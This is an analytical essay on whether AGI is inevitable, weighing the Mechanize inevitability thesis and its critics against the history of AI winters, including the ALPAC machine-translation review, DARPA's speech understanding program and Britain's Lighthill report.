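# AI winters and abandoned AI programs as evidence on whether AGI is inevitable

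## What "inevitable" means and what a collapse could show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work a person can do. Some technologists believe AGI is inevitable. Critics point to the field's history, especially its AI winters, which were long declines in AI funding and interest after periods of high expectations. The term "AI winter" goes back at least to a 1984 panel discussion that McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Histories of the field usually count two winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to about 2000, though the dates vary.

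The critics argue that a field that has collapsed twice may collapse again, so nobody can guarantee where it will end up. Whether this follows depends on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word in different senses.

### Three claims

The AGI that is supposed to be inevitable differs from speaker to speaker. In 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put his company 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI, by which he meant a system that can handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI was already here, but according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. A Comment in the journal *Nature* early in 2026, excerpted in the essay *Well, That Happened Fast*, also concluded that AGI exists, defining it as a system that can do almost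 all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, uses the strictest of these definitions. In a passage that Drago quotes in *Technocalvinism* (2025), he defines AGI as a technology that can replace human workers in every kind of labor, including physical work and any tasks that people come up with in future. The history of failed predictions matters more under Barnett's definition, which leaves a great deal to predict, than under Huang's, which leaves nothing.

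Talk of inevitability conflates three claims about AGI. The eventual claim is that someone will build it at some point. The near-term claim is that developers will build it soon by continuing to train ever larger neural networks (models whose numerical weights are learned from data) with ever more computing power. The no-control claim is that someone will build it whatever governments, companies or publics decide. The near-term and no-control claims each imply the eventual claim, but it implies neither of them. A person can be certain that AGI will arrive in some century and still think that today's language models won't lead to it, or that a treaty could delay it for generations.

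Prominent statements tend to shift between the claims. One example is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted its description of the coming passage as "both turbulent and inevitable". Amodei makes the eventual claim when he writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. He makes the no-control claim when he calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". His reasons also support different claims. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so others would soon follow it if one company held back, and that authoritarian states would carry on if every company in the democracies held back. A simple recipe is a reason to expect AGI eventually.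 Rivalry makes restraint difficult, but only while the rivals believe that the recipe works. Amodei also allows for some control over timing. He thinks that democracies could slow authoritarian states by a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment, and could use that time for more careful development.

### The argument from Mechanize

The fullest recent case for inevitability is *The future of AI is already written*, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published in October 2025. The three founded Mechanize, whose declared aim is the full automation of the economy. They argue that the choice between AI tools that assist workers and agents that replace them is a false one, because agents will be far more useful and someone will build them. In their view, everyone else can only hasten this or wait for it. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than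 to a ship's captain, since people can put barriers in the water but it will still reach the valley floor.

Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous invention. Each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, and once the earlier ones exist, several people tend to find the next at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom they quote, considered such multiple discoveries the normal pattern in science and thought solitary discoveries were the ones that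 needed explaining. To fit AI to the pattern, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Double inventions, in which people independently invent the same thing, are good evidence that a discovery rarely depends on one person. They are weaker evidence about technologies that do not exist yet. Patent filings and priority disputes record only technologies that someone invented, so a list of double inventions cannot show how often people failed to invent a possible technology. The argument is also only that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place, and nobody has a list of the prerequisites for AGI.

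When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigated and terraced fields, rectangular street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax-collecting bureaucracies and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues also cite the camera-type eye, which vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved separately. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies facing the problem will find that solution.

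Neither step shows that people could not refuse a technology they knew how to make. The essay bases that claim on a rule that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages that nothing else can supply. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent this. The essay also cites the failure of Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

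They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They answer that even perfected cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

They argue that AI falls under the rule. A machine can in principle perform any task, so a country that declined advanced AI would soon fall far behind the others. Tools that only assist workers would also lose out, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

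Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can hold the stream back for a while and that regulation may slow a technology's use, but they deny that the world can forgo a technology altogether. This is a large concession, because the essay gives no date for full automation and no limit on how long a delay might last. It therefore supports the eventual claim and part of the no-control claim, but does not address the near-term claim. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that technology pushes societies in a direction but points out that much of the world's water is not in the ocean, and that some of it has been ice for over a million years. The reply adds that the route matters even where the destination is settled. Britain was going to lose its empire, for example, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence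 displaced millions of people and cost hundreds of thousands of lives.

### Drago's reply

Arguments like these have long been called technological determinism, which Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, define as the idea that technology alone shapes society. They report that the academic study of science and technology has conclusively rejected this idea. That rejection does not refute the Mechanize thesis, because Barnett and colleagues make a claim about which technologies people will invent, and they attribute this in large part to economic incentives, which are a social force.

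Luke Drago replied to the essay later the same month. He is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that belong to individual users. He calls the thesis "technocalvinism," after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved and who is damned before anyone is born. Drago uses the term to mean a belief that removes human control and, with it, blame.

Drago cites the wheel as a counterexample to the argument from isolated societies. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built long paved roads on which carts could have run. Greeks built a mechanical device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two millennia. These cases count against the strong version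 of the thesis, that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AGI will eventually be built, because that requires only one inventor anywhere to succeed.

His examples of steering work better. Governments and investors sustained renewable energy with funding until it could compete with fossil fuels. AI got similar help. Google published the research paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when secrecy would probably have been more profitable. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI at its founding without expecting a return. Drago concludes that these choices brought advanced AI forward by decades. If he is right, the timing of AGI depends on decisions that could have gone the other way.

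His most serious charge is that nobody could prove the thesis wrong. If a technology fails to appear, its defenders can say that not enough time has passed. If people could have built it and did not, the defenders can say that it never offered a decisive advantage. He says this amounts to judging a technology's importance by the order in which it arrived. The criticism fits the treatment of cloning well, since Barnett and colleagues respond to the only counterexample they admit by allowing more time. Their rule about substitutes could still be tested, but only if someone said beforehand which technologies count as overwhelming and how many years count as a refusal, and they specify neither. As it stands, the rule is a plausible generalization from selected cases and does not justify the word "inevitable".

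Drago also asks why Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company if the outcome is coming regardless. But Barnett and colleagues think that people can and should speed up automation, so recruiting is consistent with their beliefs. This defense works only because they accept that effort affects when automation arrives. Drago's own company would also gain if engineers were persuaded of his view.

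### What the story does for AI companies

In a 2025 analysis, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, asks who benefits from the belief that AGI is coming, leaving aside whether it is. The institute argues that AI companies do, because the promise that AGI is always close keeps investors paying for data centers and chips. It says the belief also gives governments an excuse for inaction, since a rival will build AGI if one company does not, and lets AGI be offered as the answer to every other problem. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of data centers by saying that people are not organized to solve climate change anyway.

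None of this shows that the prediction is false, since a belief can be both profitable and true. The institute does offer evidence against the near-term claim, a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But that survey dates from early 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The institute's account of the mechanism is more useful. If confidence in AGI brings in money, and the money pays for progress that sustains the confidence, then part of the apparent inevitability comes from a loop that can also run backwards. A loss of confidence would cut funding and so slow progress, which is roughly what people mean by an AI winter.

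### Which claims a collapse can touch

A collapse in funding is almost no evidence against the claim that AGI will arrive "sooner or later", because that claim sets no date and is compatible with even thirty years of poor funding. Anyone who shares the Mechanize view can say that the prerequisites were missing during the winters, and for some abandoned projects that may well be true. The history could weaken the claim only if it included lines of work that were never revived, or that survived only by luck. Such cases would make it easier to believe that progress toward AGI might also stop permanently.

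The near-term claim is much more vulnerable to a collapse because it depends on progress continuing along the current path. A new collapse would cut off funding and disperse researchers. Past collapses are precedents because in each one, well-informed researchers and funders had misjudged how far a method would take them. How much weight these precedents deserve depends on whether the same causes are present today.

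A person can expect AGI soon without expecting it on the present path. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, estimates how long the next big idea would take if language models fall short. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next event is about as long as the time since the last one. In its usual form, if the last breakthrough is T years old, the chance of another within t years is t/(T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance is 50 percent within nine years and 25 percent within three.

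The post's landmarks also show how loose the rule is. They include the multi-layer neural network in 1967 and modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985. It came in 2010, and both AI winters fell between the two landmarks. Under the rule, the chance of a wait at least that long was about one in five (9/43), so the gap does not refute it, but a forecast this loose gives little support to anyone who claims to know that AGI is close.

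Critics of the no-control claim are likely to overreach when they cite cancelled AI programs as evidence against it. Agencies did stop work by cancelling programs, but the funders of the 1970s and 1980s were giving up on systems that had disappointed them. The no-control claim is about systems that work and give their owners a large advantage, and being able to cancel a failed program is poor evidence that anyone could refuse a successful one. A collapse can show how much a field depends on a few funders, and so how few decisions it would take to slow it down. Whether anyone still has that kind of leverage over AI depends on how many funders there are now and how hard they compete.

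AI winters may have only delayed progress that was coming anyway. If so, they are evidence about when AGI will arrive and about little else. Or they may have ended some lines of work for good, with choices and luck determining what survived. In that case, even the claim that AGI will eventually arrive is less secure than its defenders suppose.

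## The first American cuts: machine translation and speech, 1966–1976

In the 1960s American AI depended heavily on one military sponsor. This was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department. Its AI budget was reportedly larger than those of all other sponsors worldwide put together, and MIT and Stanford received most of it. The historian Thomas Haigh describes the arrangement in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. ARPA awarded grants without formal competition and did not require laboratories to commit to specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT and funded it generously. He went back there to run the ARPA-funded Project MAC, which included Marvin Minsky's AI group, and later returned to ARPA for a second term.

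This method, which looks like favoritism now, produced early computer graphics, time-sharing (which lets many people use one computer at once) and the work that led to the internet. It also gave AI researchers great freedom. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if the field was a servant of the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

That freedom left the field vulnerable. Haigh points out that a handful of laboratories did most of the research, that they needed large and expensive computers, and that they had produced almost nothing a company would buy. Without customers, AI researchers had to persuade a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organization. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later recalled that his colleagues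 felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. A laboratory that had never agreed on deliverables also had little to show when a new official asked what the money had bought.

### The review of machine translation

The first large cut was to machine translation. Its main sponsors were the Air Force, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which wanted to read Russian science. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers took it for a breakthrough, and a decade of government funding followed.

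By 1963 the agencies were hearing conflicting opinions about the prospects of machine translation, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which met from April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its other members were the psychologist John B. Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett (who resigned within the year), the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation but, according to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, had become disillusioned with its progress and given it up.

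ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gives two grounds on which the government could justify funding such research. The work could be good science relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or better performance. The committee decided that the sponsors' motive had been mostly practical, so it began by asking whether the government needed more translation at all.

They found that it did not. The government's main translation service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. About 500 translators were registered for work with the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. Scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. Agencies spent about $13 million a year on translation and had spent about $20 million over ten years on research into machine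 translation and related subjects.

Carroll then tested translation quality with passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, in three human and three machine translations. He had 36 people rate 144 sentences each. Half of them could read scientific Russian and half knew no Russian. They scored each sentence's intelligibility from 1 to 9, where 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. To measure accuracy, they then looked at the original, or at a careful English version of it, and rated how much this added to what they had understood. If a translation had missed the meaning, the original would seem highly informative. Among the raters without Russian, the human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations averaged 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73.

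The committee also worked out whether raw machine output was cheap enough to be worth the trouble. For 1,000 Russian words, the government's translation service charged the equivalent of $21.60 and the machine cost $7.63. But readers needed about 0.16 hours for the machine version and 0.08 hours for the human one, and ALPAC valued an hour of their time at $10. With N readers, the saving from using the machine was therefore:

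21.60 − 7.63 − N × 10 × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N dollars

Machine translation lost money when a document had 18 or more readers. In one agency that the committee examined, about 90 percent of translations went to 175 readers.

The result is sensitive to the reading speeds, which came from Carroll's finding that people took twice as long to read raw machine output. In another test that ALPAC cites, readers of machine-translated physics were only 21 percent slower, though their comprehension was 29 percent lower. At that speed, machine translation would have been cheaper for up to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers. It would still have cost more at 175 readers, but the case against using it for specialized documents is much less clear than the figure of 18 suggests.

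Human editors could repair the machine output, but that added to the cost. The Air Force spent about $36 per 1,000 Russian words on machine translation with editing, compared with $33 for outside translators, and an average document took 109 days. Georgetown's project had also resorted to editors after eight years of work. ALPAC defined machine translation as useful translation without human help. It concluded that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine in this sense and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

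### What ended after the report

The committee still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, and it suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five centers. Pierce wrote that recommendation separately because officials at the Academy feared that the report, read alone, would end support for the whole subject. The committee also quoted Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, although he could not say when.

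Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. Soon afterwards, Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions were still working on it.

The report was not the only cause of the cuts. Hutchins notes that government-funded projects had ended at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and that Georgetown had received no government funding after 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas project resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Peter Toma, who had left Georgetown in 1962, was developing a forerunner of the commercial system Systran.

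Hutchins also disputes some of ALPAC's evidence. The committee printed recent machine translations beside the 1954 sentences and remarked that the older ones read better. But the 1954 program handled only sentences chosen for it, while the later systems were given unprepared text, and two of the four were still prototypes. He puts the cost of the research nearer to $12 or $13 million, since the larger total included conferences, the committee's own expenses and probably much Air Force computer equipment. His most serious criticism is that the committee considered only the American government's need for Russian science and ignored commerce. He agrees, though, that the translations were poor and did not justify what the government had spent.

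The ALPAC report is therefore fair evidence that the methods of the time had failed, but weak evidence about machine translation in general. The committee's members admitted that they might have felt differently if they had found a pressing need for it. A committee studying a multinational company instead might have seen the same scores and asked for better systems.

### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress put pressure on ARPA's own research for reasons unrelated to how well AI worked. During the Vietnam War, Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield objected to the military's influence on universities. He claimed that the Defense Department had spent $400 million in a year on research unconnected to its mission. Officials answered that the $400 million was their total for relatively basic research, much of which served present or possible military needs.

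Congress adopted his restriction as section 203 of the annual defense authorization, *Public Law 91-121*, which became law on November 19, 1969. The section barred spending on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It applied only to money that the act authorized for fiscal year 1970, including about $7.2 billion for military research and development. The section did not mention ARPA or AI.

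In April 1970 Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, to review how the department was applying the section and what had happened to government equipment from disqualified projects. The office published its review that June as *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970).

Congress used looser wording in October 1970. Under *Public Law 91-441*, research that contractors undertook on their own initiative and then charged to the government needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, as judged by the Secretary of Defense. Almost any computing research could meet that test.

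Some histories date the ban later. Haigh, in a Communications of the ACM column, places it in 1973 and describes it as a law aimed explicitly at ARPA. He does not name the statute, but his description closely matches section 203, which covered the whole department. He also connects the law with the agency's 1972 change of name to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The safest account is that Congress imposed the strict test in 1969, for one year's money, and relaxed at least part of it in 1970, while the pressure on the agency continued into the 1970s. Haigh reports that DARPA asked for more direct military justification and attached more conditions to its grants, and that basic research shifted toward the National Science Foundation.

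The amendment cannot have cut off AI funding by itself, because two years after it passed, ARPA began an ambitious new AI program. But unlike the grants of the 1960s, the program had a deadline and numerical targets.

### Speech understanding

Klinger writes in *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing* that by the mid-1970s researchers had replaced machine translation with "much narrower goals", such as letting people give a computer spoken instructions for a particular job. Paxton (1977) explains in *A Framework For Speech Understanding* that the Speech Understanding Research program aimed to recognize continuous speech about a well-specified task by using grammar, meaning and context. The machine would not have to identify every sound correctly if it could rule out sentences that made no sense.

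A study group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University set the targets in 1971. By 1976, a system should accept connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone. It should misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and process speech in a few times its duration on a computer that could execute 100 million instructions per second. The group allowed a highly artificial grammar and a narrow subject. Some of its members, including Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon and William Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), later led teams that competed to meet the targets.

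Carnegie Mellon built two systems. In one, Hearsay-II, separate programs with knowledge of sounds, words or grammar posted their guesses in a shared store and could build on one another's guesses. Erman and Lesser (1978) describe the version demonstrated in September 1976, at the end of the five years. BBN's HWIM answered questions about a travel budget, such as how much was left in the speech understanding budget. The System Development Corporation worked on another system, at first with the Stanford Research Institute.

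The second Carnegie Mellon system, Harpy, did much of its computation before anyone spoke. Its designers supplied a grammar that listed the permitted questions about a collection of documents, a pronunciation dictionary, and rules for how sounds change where words meet. A program compiled these into one network of about 15,000 points, each representing a speech sound. Each path through the network represented one possible pronunciation of a permitted sentence.

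To recognize a sentence, Harpy cut the recording into short segments and compared each one with stored samples of speech sounds, adjusted to the speaker. It then moved through the network segment by segment, keeping a running score for each route. At every step it dropped the routes that scored well below the best one, a method now known as beam search. When the speech ended, it traced back the best surviving route and read off the words. Because it kept several routes, an unclear sound early in the sentence did not necessarily ruin the result. It ran quickly because it never went back to the routes it had dropped.

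Harpy's grammar made the problem much smaller. On average, about 33 words from a vocabulary of 1,011 could follow at any point, so a six-word question had roughly 33⁶, or 1.3 billion, possible forms, compared with about 10¹⁸ if any word could follow any other. HWIM's grammar allowed about 196 words at each point, and therefore some 40,000 times as many six-word questions as Harpy's. Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who had sat on the study group, compared the systems in a 1977 review.

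| System | Built by | Vocabulary | Words possible at each point | Sentences understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 33 | 95% |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 1,011 | 33 | about 90% |
| HWIM | BBN | 1,097 | 196 | 44% |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 1,000 | 105 | 24% |

Harpy met the written targets. It understood male and female speakers, made half the permitted errors, and needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, roughly a tenth of what the study group had allowed. But the study group had specified a hypothetical fast computer. On the machine Carnegie Mellon used, Harpy took about 80 times as long as the speech, so a three-second question took four minutes.

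The scores also do not show that Harpy's method was better than BBN's. The study group had set the size of the vocabulary but not how many words the grammar could allow at each point, so each team decided how hard its own test would be. BBN chose a much freer form of English, which increased its errors. Harpy could not recognize a sentence outside its network, and its designers had to recompile the network whenever they changed the grammar.

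### Why the speech money stopped

DARPA let the speech program run its full five years but did not follow it with a second phase. According to a popular account, the agency cancelled a contract with Carnegie Mellon worth $3 million a year in 1974 because it had expected a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands and felt duped when the university's system understood only words in a set order. The date does not fit, since Carnegie Mellon was still demonstrating its systems for the project in September 1976. DARPA may have cut some other money at the university.

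The complaint about word order is also unfair as a judgment of the program, because the 1971 plan expressly allowed an artificial grammar. If DARPA's managers wanted free speech in a cockpit, they were holding the researchers to a goal that the study group had never set. George Heilmeier, who became the agency's director in 1975, asked programs to show a definite military use, which was hard to do for a slow system that looked up documents. The disagreement over how to compare the test results cannot have helped. How much each of these mattered is uncertain, but the program was not cut for missing its targets.

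The two programs therefore deserve different weight as precedents. Machine translation lost its funding after a review measured its output and found it poor, whereas the speech program lost its funding after one of its systems, Harpy, had passed the agreed test. Later speech recognizers also used Harpy's network and beam search. IBM was already funding its own statistical work on speech, so research on the problem continued in the United States after DARPA's decision. Counting both cancellations as technical failures would overstate how often the methods failed.

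The speech case supports critics of the no-control claim slightly more than the translation case does, because officials stopped a program that had done what its planners asked. But they gave up very little, since Harpy needed minutes to recognize a short question about documents.

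## The Lighthill report and the disputed winter of the 1970s

Writers who count an AI winter in the 1970s usually blame a British report for starting it. In July 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill finished a harsh survey of AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities. The council published it in 1973 with replies from four other academics. The collection, *Lighthill Report* (1973) by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, is the main record of the dispute. Lighthill reviewed British AI alone, had never worked in the field and ran no tests, whereas the committee that reviewed machine translation in America had at least tested its output.

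### Why the council wanted a survey

The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The most important British laboratory was at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had founded the country's oldest AI group. Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC System 10, the American computer that most US AI researchers used. In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to Lighthill, a Cambridge professor and an authority on fluid dynamics. Lighthill read the literature, wrote to researchers and visited some of them. His papers, which the historian Jon Agar studied for *What is science for?* (2020), show that he worked 39 days on the survey and charged £12.60 a day.

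The survey was less independent than it looked. Agar found that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Thomas Haigh goes further, writing in *Communications of the ACM* that the council commissioned the survey specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. The published text is not enough to settle this, because Lighthill removed all his comments on particular British projects before publication.

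Agar also thinks Lighthill believed what he wrote. Throughout his career Lighthill held that the best research stays close to practical problems. He once delayed a major paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Given these views, he needed little steering to dislike research on robots that did no useful work.

Michie objected to the procedure as well as the verdict. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990) he points out that the council already had a review of computing from its own committee, which had picked out machine intelligence for more support. Flowers read that review in draft and then commissioned Lighthill personally. Michie lost the most from Lighthill's report, but the review he describes did exist. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who also worked at Edinburgh, discussed it in his contribution to the symposium and thought its case for machine intelligence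 was poor. He complained that the reviewers had grouped unrelated subjects merely because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought.

### Three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, meaning programs that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, recognizing speech or assembling products. Category C was computer-based study of the central nervous system. Researchers built models of the brain or of psychological processes and compared them with experiments. Category B was the "bridge" between the two. Its main activity was building robots, a term Lighthill stretched to cover any program that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, such as playing chess or stacking blocks on an imaginary table.

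Lighthill judged category A against ordinary engineering. Smith's Aviation had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system, which the British regulator certified after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. AI had no comparable achievement, and it had succeeded only where programmers supplied a great deal of specialist knowledge, as in DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Category C had helped psychologists tell workable theories from unworkable ones, though it too had disappointed its researchers.

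Lighthill was much harder on category B. He saw no good reason for it except its contribution to A and C, which he thought was small. After some 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club players. He wrote that a general-purpose problem solver "seems as remote as ever". He predicted that over the next 25 years automation would join engineering, brain modeling would join psychology and neurobiology, and category B would lose first its prestige and then its funding.

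Lighthill may have got his picture of the field from Michie himself. In a survey of British computing published in 1965, Michie drew the field as a dumbbell, with advanced automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so similar that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

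### The combinatorial explosion

The general reason Lighthill gave for the disappointments was that researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion. A program that can choose among n moves at each of r steps in a puzzle has nʳ possible paths to search. With ten choices per step, there are a million paths after 6 steps and a trillion after 12. The table is based on a machine that checks a million paths a second, a generous speed for 1973.

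| Steps | Paths with ten choices per step | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 9 | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years |

If each step of a search multiplies the possibilities by ten, a computer a thousand times faster would get only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill therefore did not expect better hardware to make general methods work. He applied the same reasoning to knowledge. A program that has to combine its facts in threes must consider 161,700 combinations if it holds 100 facts, and about 166 million if it holds 1,000.

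Programmers could avoid most of the search with heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who replied to the survey, gave the example of going to London first when traveling from Cambridge to Edinburgh. The rule is not always right, but it saves the traveler from checking every railway line in England. If a heuristic cut ten choices to two at each step, a twelve-step problem would have only 4,096 paths.

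Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he objected that people had to supply them, so the intelligence in the program was really the programmer's, and each new subject needed new rules. He made the same point about the most admired AI program of the day, Terry Winograd's at MIT, which gave sensible replies to typed commands and questions about colored blocks. Lighthill praised it warmly, but a large computer had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table of blocks, and he thought the combinatorial explosion would defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

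Nobody disputed the arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the problem for years and that learning how to write good heuristics was one of the aims of category B. He admitted that no way of making a program develop its own heuristics was in sight, and said nobody could know how far or how soon researchers would get around the explosion.

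The disagreement therefore came down to whether people would always have to write the rules. They did not, as AlphaGo showed in 2016, more than forty years after the report. The Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players with the help of neural networks that had learned which moves were worth examining. Lighthill had reported a general view among students of the subject that learning systems with broad knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and that view was correct. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000. His argument was a good one against the near-term claim made in 1972, when some scientists were writing to him about human-scale machine intelligence in the 1980s, but it had no bearing on whether machines would eventually reach that level.

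### The replies and the debate

The four published replies did not divide neatly between AI researchers and outsiders. Needham mostly agreed with Lighthill. He called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities, and thought the council should neither cut off everything that carried the label nor give it privileged access to money. Longuet-Higgins accepted most of the criticism of AI as technology, but thought its real value was scientific, because running a theory of thought as a program immediately reveals the theory's defects.

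Sutherland defended category B but renamed it basic research, meaning research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behavior, whether or not animals use them or industry wants them. He argued that this research had produced most of the useful ideas, including the programming languages that Lighthill admired. Winograd's program rested on ten years of such work. But Sutherland judged much British work to be about seven years behind that of the main American laboratories, and he advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million. He wanted the council to send young researchers to America, buy the DEC machine and support the few people who showed real ability.

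Michie rejected that estimate of British work and attacked the survey's methods. Lighthill's list of fifty names included leading Americans such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, but according to Michie, Lighthill had only read their work and had not asked their opinions. Michie also compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test theories of airflow. He said that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the flight of birds, and he thought AI was trying to find the equivalent of aerodynamics.

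One of his complaints is less reliable because he gave two conflicting accounts of it. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robotics work. In his 1990 article he wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot but did not want anyone to operate or explain it. Either version would count against the survey.

McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, made the best case against the categories. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* he wrote that they left no room for the field's main subject, the structure of information and problem solving, whether in people, animals or machines. He also answered the example of the landing system, which worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a clear, straight runway. A machine that had to find an unprepared dirt strip, tell it from a road and avoid the cows on it would need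 the methods Lighthill dismissed.

These objections considerably weaken Lighthill's verdict on category B. He had defined the category as work with no aim of its own, so he could credit any useful result to A or C, and B was almost certain to be judged a failure. He counted DENDRAL as automation, for example, and credited the benefits of Winograd's program mainly to the study of human language.

McCarthy thought AI had been "only moderately successful" so far. He complained of papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how, and of inventors who expected one general scheme to solve everything and published predictions based on it. Lighthill's critics therefore accepted much of his account of the past but rejected his conclusion about what to fund.

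In 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London, in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory. Gregory was a psychologist of perception who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh until 1970, so he represented the cooperation between brain research and computing that Lighthill wanted to discourage. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten other American researchers also wrote to Flowers in May 1973. By then the main decision about Michie's laboratory had gone against him.

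### What Britain cut

Edinburgh's best-known project was FREDDY, a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand that could assemble simple toys. Michie dates its end to February 1973, two months before the council published the survey. The survey could still have been the cause, because it had been circulating privately among government departments since the previous year. Michie writes that the loss of funding then drove trained researchers abroad, and that the most gifted left first because they could most easily find posts there.

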